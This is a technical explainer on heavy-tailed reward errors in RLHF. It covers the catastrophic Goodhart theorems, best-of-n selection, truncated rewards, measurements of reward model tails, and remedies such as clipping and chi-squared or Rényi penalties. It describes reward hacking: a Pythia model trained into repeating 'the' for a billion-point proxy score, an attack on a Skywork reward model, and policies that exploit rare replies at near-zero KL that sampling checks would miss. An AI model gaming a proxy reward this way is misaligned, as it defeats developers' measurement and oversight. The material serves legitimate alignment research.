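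The cumulant series can't be used here, because the average of r³ is infinite and so the skewness term doesn't exist. If the logarithm of the reward is normally distributed instead, the reward is still heavy-tailed and every cumulant is finite, but the series converges only at t = 0. The covariance does describe optimisation for low scores. For negative t, exp(t·r) is at most 1, so the tilted policy exists, and the slope of its mean reward approaches the variance as t rises to zero. For positive t, the training objective has no maximum, whatever the KL coefficient.

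### Gaining 15 points for 0.0003 nats

An infinite Z(t) shows only that the objective has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean. For any target M, however large, and any KL budget ε > 0, however small, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

The proof constructs a policy with a much higher mean score at almost no KL. The construction multiplies the probabilities of all replies that score above a high threshold x₀ by the same factor, so that they sum to c/x₀ for some constant c, and scales the probabilities of all other replies down slightly to compensate. In the power-law example, replies above x₀ have an average score of 1.5·x₀, so they contribute (c/x₀)·1.5·x₀ = 1.5c to the new mean, whatever the threshold. With c = 10, the gain is about 15.

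Both groups keep their internal proportions, so the KL divergence depends only on the two groups' total probabilities, as it does for a pass/fail reward. Nearly all of it comes from the high scorers:

KL ≈ (c/x₀) · [log((c/x₀) / P₀(r > x₀)) − 1].

| Threshold x₀ | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding it, base model | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Chance of exceeding it, new policy | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
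| Gain in mean reward | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.000004 |
| Gain predicted from KL | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

As the threshold rises, high scorers become rarer under the new policy, but each one scores more, so the gain stays the same. Their rarity reduces the divergence, because the logarithm grows far too slowly to offset the factor 1/x₀.

The same argument works for every heavy-tailed reward. The divergence is at most about (c/x₀)·log(1/P₀(r > x₀)). A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so as x₀ grows, the logarithm becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of x₀ and the bound goes to zero. The gain stays at c or more in the limit, because every favoured reply scores above x₀. The gain can even grow while the divergence shrinks. If the new chance of exceeding x₀ is x₀^(−0.8) instead of 10/x₀, a threshold of 10²⁰ gives a gain of 15,000 at about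 10⁻¹⁴ nats. Kwa and colleagues plot this version for Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail also falls as 1/x³.

When the tails are heavy but thinner, the construction needs far rarer replies. If the chance of exceeding x is exp(−√x), a gain of about 10 at a KL of 0.02 nats requires a threshold of about 250,000, and only one base-model reply in 10²¹⁷ exceeds that. The theorem still holds, but whether it matters in practice depends on whether such replies exist and anything could find them.

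Another theorem extends the result to language models. It assumes that each step appends the chosen token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over replies then corresponds to a policy that chooses one token at a time, so the construction applies directly.

### What happens to the true reward

The gain in the table is in the proxy reward. Bounded features hardly change at such a small KL. For any policy, the frequency of a yes-or-no feature can differ from its base rate by at most √(KL/2), which is 1.2 percentage points at 0.0003 nats. In this construction, the frequency changes by at most 0.001 percentage points.

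Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is light-tailed under the base model, a bound on the KL divergence limits how much its mean can rise, and this limit goes to zero as the divergence does. The entropy inequality from the section on normal rewards gives a quick proof, because it needs K(t) to be finite only for some positive t. Together, the two theorems describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their true reward ends up no higher than the base model's. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. The true reward could also fall, because the light-tail condition restricts only the upper tail.

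They contrast this with a case in which optimisation succeeds. The proxy is the true reward plus an error, and they assume that

- both parts are light-tailed,
- they are independent of each other,
- the true reward has no upper limit, and
- the proxy has a continuous distribution.

As the KL coefficient goes to zero, the true reward of the optimal policy then goes to infinity. The formal statement omits the independence assumption, but they say in their discussion that the theorem requires it. Without it, the error could be −2 times the true reward. The proxy would then be the true reward with its sign reversed, and optimisation would drive the true reward down without limit.

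The theorem also assumes that the tails fall faster than every exponential. Otherwise the optimal policy stops existing at a finite tilt strength, as it did at t = 1 for the exponential reward. With these assumptions, the result follows from the argument for independent errors in the section on experiments.

### The same divide without a KL penalty

The problem could lie in the KL divergence, so Kwa and colleagues also consider a different kind of optimisation, which samples replies from the base model and accepts only those with a proxy score above a threshold. They study what happens to the average true reward as the threshold goes to infinity, assuming that error and true reward are independent and that the true reward has a finite mean.

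The average true reward returns to its base value if the error is subexponential and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. An error is subexponential if the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single draw does, so a large sum usually comes from one extreme draw. The true reward's tail is light enough if its probability of exceeding x, divided by the error's probability of exceeding x, shrinks faster than 1/x^p for some p above 1 as x grows.

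By contrast, the average true reward grows without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the ratio P(error > x + 1) / P(error > x) goes to zero as x grows. Normally distributed errors meet the second condition. The true reward may be heavy-tailed in this case, so a heavy-tailed proxy is not always a bad sign.

*Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on best-of-n, explains the divide by looking at replies with a given high proxy score s. Their true reward is distributed roughly as under the base model, but tilted toward higher values. The strength of this local tilt is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at s. For a normal error, this rate grows with s, so the average true reward keeps rising with the score. For an error with the 1/x³ tail, the rate is 4/s, which goes to zero as s grows. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, replies with a proxy score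 of 100 have a true reward only about 0.04 above average.

Neither theorem covers an exponential error, because its rate is constant. If its mean is 1 and the true reward has a standard normal distribution, the average true reward levels off at one standard deviation above its base value as selection gets stronger.

Kwa and colleagues tested the difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors using best-of-n on artificial distributions, with n up to 65,536. The true reward had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so at first most of the variation in the proxy came from the true reward. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose and later fell in all six cases, and in five of them the decline began between n = 100 and n = 1,000. With errors from the Lévy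 distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no mean, the true reward never rose significantly.

### Whether training would find such a policy

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems about KL show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed KL coefficient, they consider it more likely that both the reward and the divergence grow during training, which could still allow the true reward to rise.

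Sampling is one obstacle, because reinforcement learning can reward only replies that the model produces. With a threshold of 10⁶, the base model produces a favoured reply once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so training that starts from the base model would never sample one. To reach one, training would need a series of moderately unusual replies, each scoring higher than the last and each likely enough to be sampled.

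In one experiment, the researchers trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO against a reward model plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL coefficient to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, replies were readable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they were mostly repetitions of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can follow a heavy-tailed error when the score rises gradually and the model can easily produce high-scoring text. The researchers built the error for this experiment, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

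They also suspect that a fixed KL budget would leave the true reward near its base level. Once the proxy reward is very large, making the rare exploits more severe raises it with less KL than improving ordinary replies does. They argue for this with a toy model but do not prove it.

If training did find such a policy, ordinary checks would probably miss it. At a threshold of 10⁶, only one reply in 100,000 is unusual, so a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing one. For the same reason, the measured KL divergence would look like zero. Even when an unusual reply does appear, training software can understate the divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the common practice of clipping each sampled log-ratio between the new and old probabilities to stabilise training, and finds that it introduces an error that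 more data doesn't remove. In this example the log-ratio of an unusual reply is about 30, so clipping it at 5 would reduce the measured penalty to about a seventh of its true value.

### Cutting the reward off at 1,000

A real language model always has a highest-scoring reply, so its reward is never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

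If we bound the reward by removing all replies that score above 1,000 from the same power law, we lose one reply in a billion, and the variance falls only from 0.750 to 0.747. The tilted policy now exists at every t, and the cumulant series has a positive radius of convergence.

| Tilt strength t | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gain in mean reward | 0.018 | 0.83 | 77 | 457 | 864 |
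| Covariance prediction | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Share of replies scoring above 500 | 0.001% | 0.09% | 8% | 48% | 91% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 19 |

Even the last column counts as light optimisation by the usual standard, because t times the standard deviation of the reward is only 0.02. But the gain reaches 470 just past t = 0.0225, where the covariance prediction is 0.017.

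The jump is smooth but steep, and it has the same cause as the S-shaped curve for pass/fail rewards. At t = 0.0225, the tilted density falls until the score reaches 178, then rises up to the cut-off. The policy therefore produces two groups of replies, ordinary ones that score around 1.5 and others that score close to 1,000, with almost nothing in between. As t rises, probability moves from the first group to the second. At t = 0.0225, about 40% of the policy's replies score above 900, compared with one in 2.7 billion from the base model.

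Base-model samples don't reveal this problem. The highest score among a million of them is usually not far above 100. Reweighting them by exp(t·r), the check recommended earlier, would give an estimated gain of about 0.02 at t = 0.0225, which agrees with the covariance prediction.

The cut-off L determines where the jump occurs. Replies near L have a base probability of order 1/L³, and the tilt multiplies it by about exp(t·L), so the two populations become equal when t·L is slightly more than 3·log L. That happens at t = 0.15 for a cut-off of 100, 0.023 for 1,000, 0.003 for 10,000 and 0.00004 for a million. Raising the cut-off makes the jump occur at a smaller t and increases the gain. A developer who knows that the reward is bounded but doesn't know the bound therefore can't say which values of t are safe.

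Bounding the reward is much more useful to a developer who controls the KL divergence. At 0.0003 nats, where the unbounded reward allowed a gain of 15, no policy can now gain more than about 0.03. A gain of 15 now requires about a quarter of a nat. The KL form of the prediction is still poor. At 0.011 nats it predicts a gain of 0.13, while the actual gain is 0.83, but this factor-of-six error is far smaller than the errors at known t.

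### What measurements of reward models show

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores for the texts from the chat model, apart from a slight left skew. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the researchers judged them consistent with a light tail. The chat model's texts matter more for the theory, since no developer would use a base model that produces random tokens.

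They then searched for extreme scores using an optimisation method designed to find token sequences that defeat a model's safety training. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and the chat model's log-probability for it was −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy could gain far more reward per nat. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

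These results are consistent with light tails in the reward, but the theorems concern the error, which nobody observed. If the reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, though the error and the true reward could both be heavy-tailed and cancel. The researchers also think that real errors depend on quality, a problem that light tails don't fix, and that this is probably why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

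Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined nine reward distributions on questions from a mathematics competition, using a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores in all nine. This is a good sign for moderate optimisation, though it is little evidence about replies that occur once in a million samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* likewise describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

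The same paper shows that optimisation can produce a heavier tail than appears with ordinary prompts. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it token numbers directly, so the sequences did not have to be sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the scores had a markedly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attack bypasses the usual route from text to score, so it demonstrates a weakness in the reward model more than a risk in standard training.

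Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), four language models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier gave every completion a probability of being toxic. Fits to the highest 5% of these probabilities suggested extremely heavy tails, with a chance of exceeding x that falls only about as fast as 1/x. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the tails were light for all four models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change its tail considerably, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000 prompts. Zhou calculates that detecting a modest difference in tail shape between two models takes about 31,000 prompts for each.

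Zhou treats the apparent heavy tails as artefacts of a bounded scale. For reward optimisation, the relevant scale is the one used in the exponent. Toxicity probabilities averaged about 0.003 and could reach 1, so a developer who optimised for such a score would be working with a distribution like the truncated power law, in which rare replies score hundreds of times the mean. Optimising for the log-odds would give a different result.

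It also matters which replies make up the tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. If both groups are normally distributed, best-of-n then improves at first and eventually selects wrong answers. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

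n = exp((difference in means)² / (2·(difference in standard deviations)²)).

Even without a heavy tail, n is only about 7 if correct answers score 1 point higher on average and wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation 0.5 points larger. Conversely, Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the tail.

These measurements all concern learned scorers, but rewards taken from the world can be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. If profit is the real goal, this reward has no error in the usual sense, but the covariance prediction for its mean still fails.

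### What the remedies guarantee

A KL penalty is sometimes defended as a fallback for an imperfect proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge that doesn't repair the proxy but limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves. When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, however, keeping the policy close in KL doesn't limit how much the mean proxy score can change. Formal guarantees for learning under a KL penalty usually exclude heavy-tailed errors. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), for instance, assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

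Several alternatives do limit the gain. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, and the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the base model's outputs.

| Method | Largest possible gain in mean reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget | none for a heavy tail | – |
| KL budget and a reward with range B | (B/2)·√(2·KL) | reward bounded |
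| Best-of-n | σ·(n − 1)/√(2n − 1) | finite variance |
| Chi-squared budget | σ·√χ² | finite variance |

Bounding the reward is the simplest remedy. In the power-law example, clipping scores at 10 changes the score of one reply in a thousand but removes a quarter of the variance. At t = 0.0225, the covariance prediction for the clipped reward is only about 4% too low. The bound must apply to each reply's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward instead still lets a policy reach nearly the maximum at almost no KL.

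Clipping changes the goal, though, which is harmless only if the extreme scores are errors. When they are real, as for the trading agent, the clipped reward no longer reflects how large the biggest gains and losses are. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping could itself introduce reward error.

Selecting by rank avoids the need to choose a clipping point. Best-of-n caps each reply's weight, as shown earlier, so its chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which gives the limit in the table. For n = 16 in the power-law example, the limit is 2.3 and the actual gain is 1.9. The limit bounds the size of the gain but does not guarantee that the gain is real. If the error has a heavy tail, the quality of replies selected by rank still drifts back to the base model's, as the results on conditioning show.

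The chi-squared limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any feature f, the shift is the base-model average of (π/π₀ − 1)·(f − E₀[f]), which can't exceed √(χ²·variance of f) in size. Close to the base model, χ² is about 2·KL, so this gives the square-root law as a strict limit for every reward with finite variance. The policy that gained 15 points at 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, because squaring the probability ratios gives much more weight to rare replies that add very little to the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues apply the same inequality to reward errors. The average error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data.

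A chi-squared penalty also repairs the covariance prediction. Suppose the developer maximises the average reward minus χ²/(2t). Setting the derivative with respect to each reply's probability ratio to zero gives

π(y)/π₀(y) = 1 + t·(r(y) − E₀[r]).

The weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and every feature's average shifts by exactly t·Cov₀(f,r). This holds until the lowest-scoring reply's weight reaches zero, which happens at t = 2 in the power-law example. For a pass/fail reward, it happens at t = 1/p, where the predicted pass rate reaches 100%. Beyond that point, the optimum drops the lowest-scoring replies and weights the others by how far they exceed a threshold. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives this form. Before that point, if the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error with finite variance,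 the average true reward rises by t times its own variance, however heavy the error's tail.

That paper compares KL with Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member is log(1 + χ²). Its general guarantee covers tails such as exp(−√x) but not power laws, for which the Cauchy–Schwarz limit can be used. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model whose scores they had raised to powers of up to 10, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking but stretches the tails. A larger reward model served as the true reward. Under a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. All runs used the same coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so part of the benefit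 may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

The guarantee assumes that training can measure the divergence. In the policy with a divergence of 100 million, all of it comes from one reply in 100,000, so a penalty estimated from a few thousand samples would usually miss it. The protection also doesn't extend to a second round. After one round with the linear weights, the chance of exceeding x in the power-law example falls only as 1/x², which makes the variance of the reward infinite. A developer who used the new policy as the base model would have no limit on the next gain.
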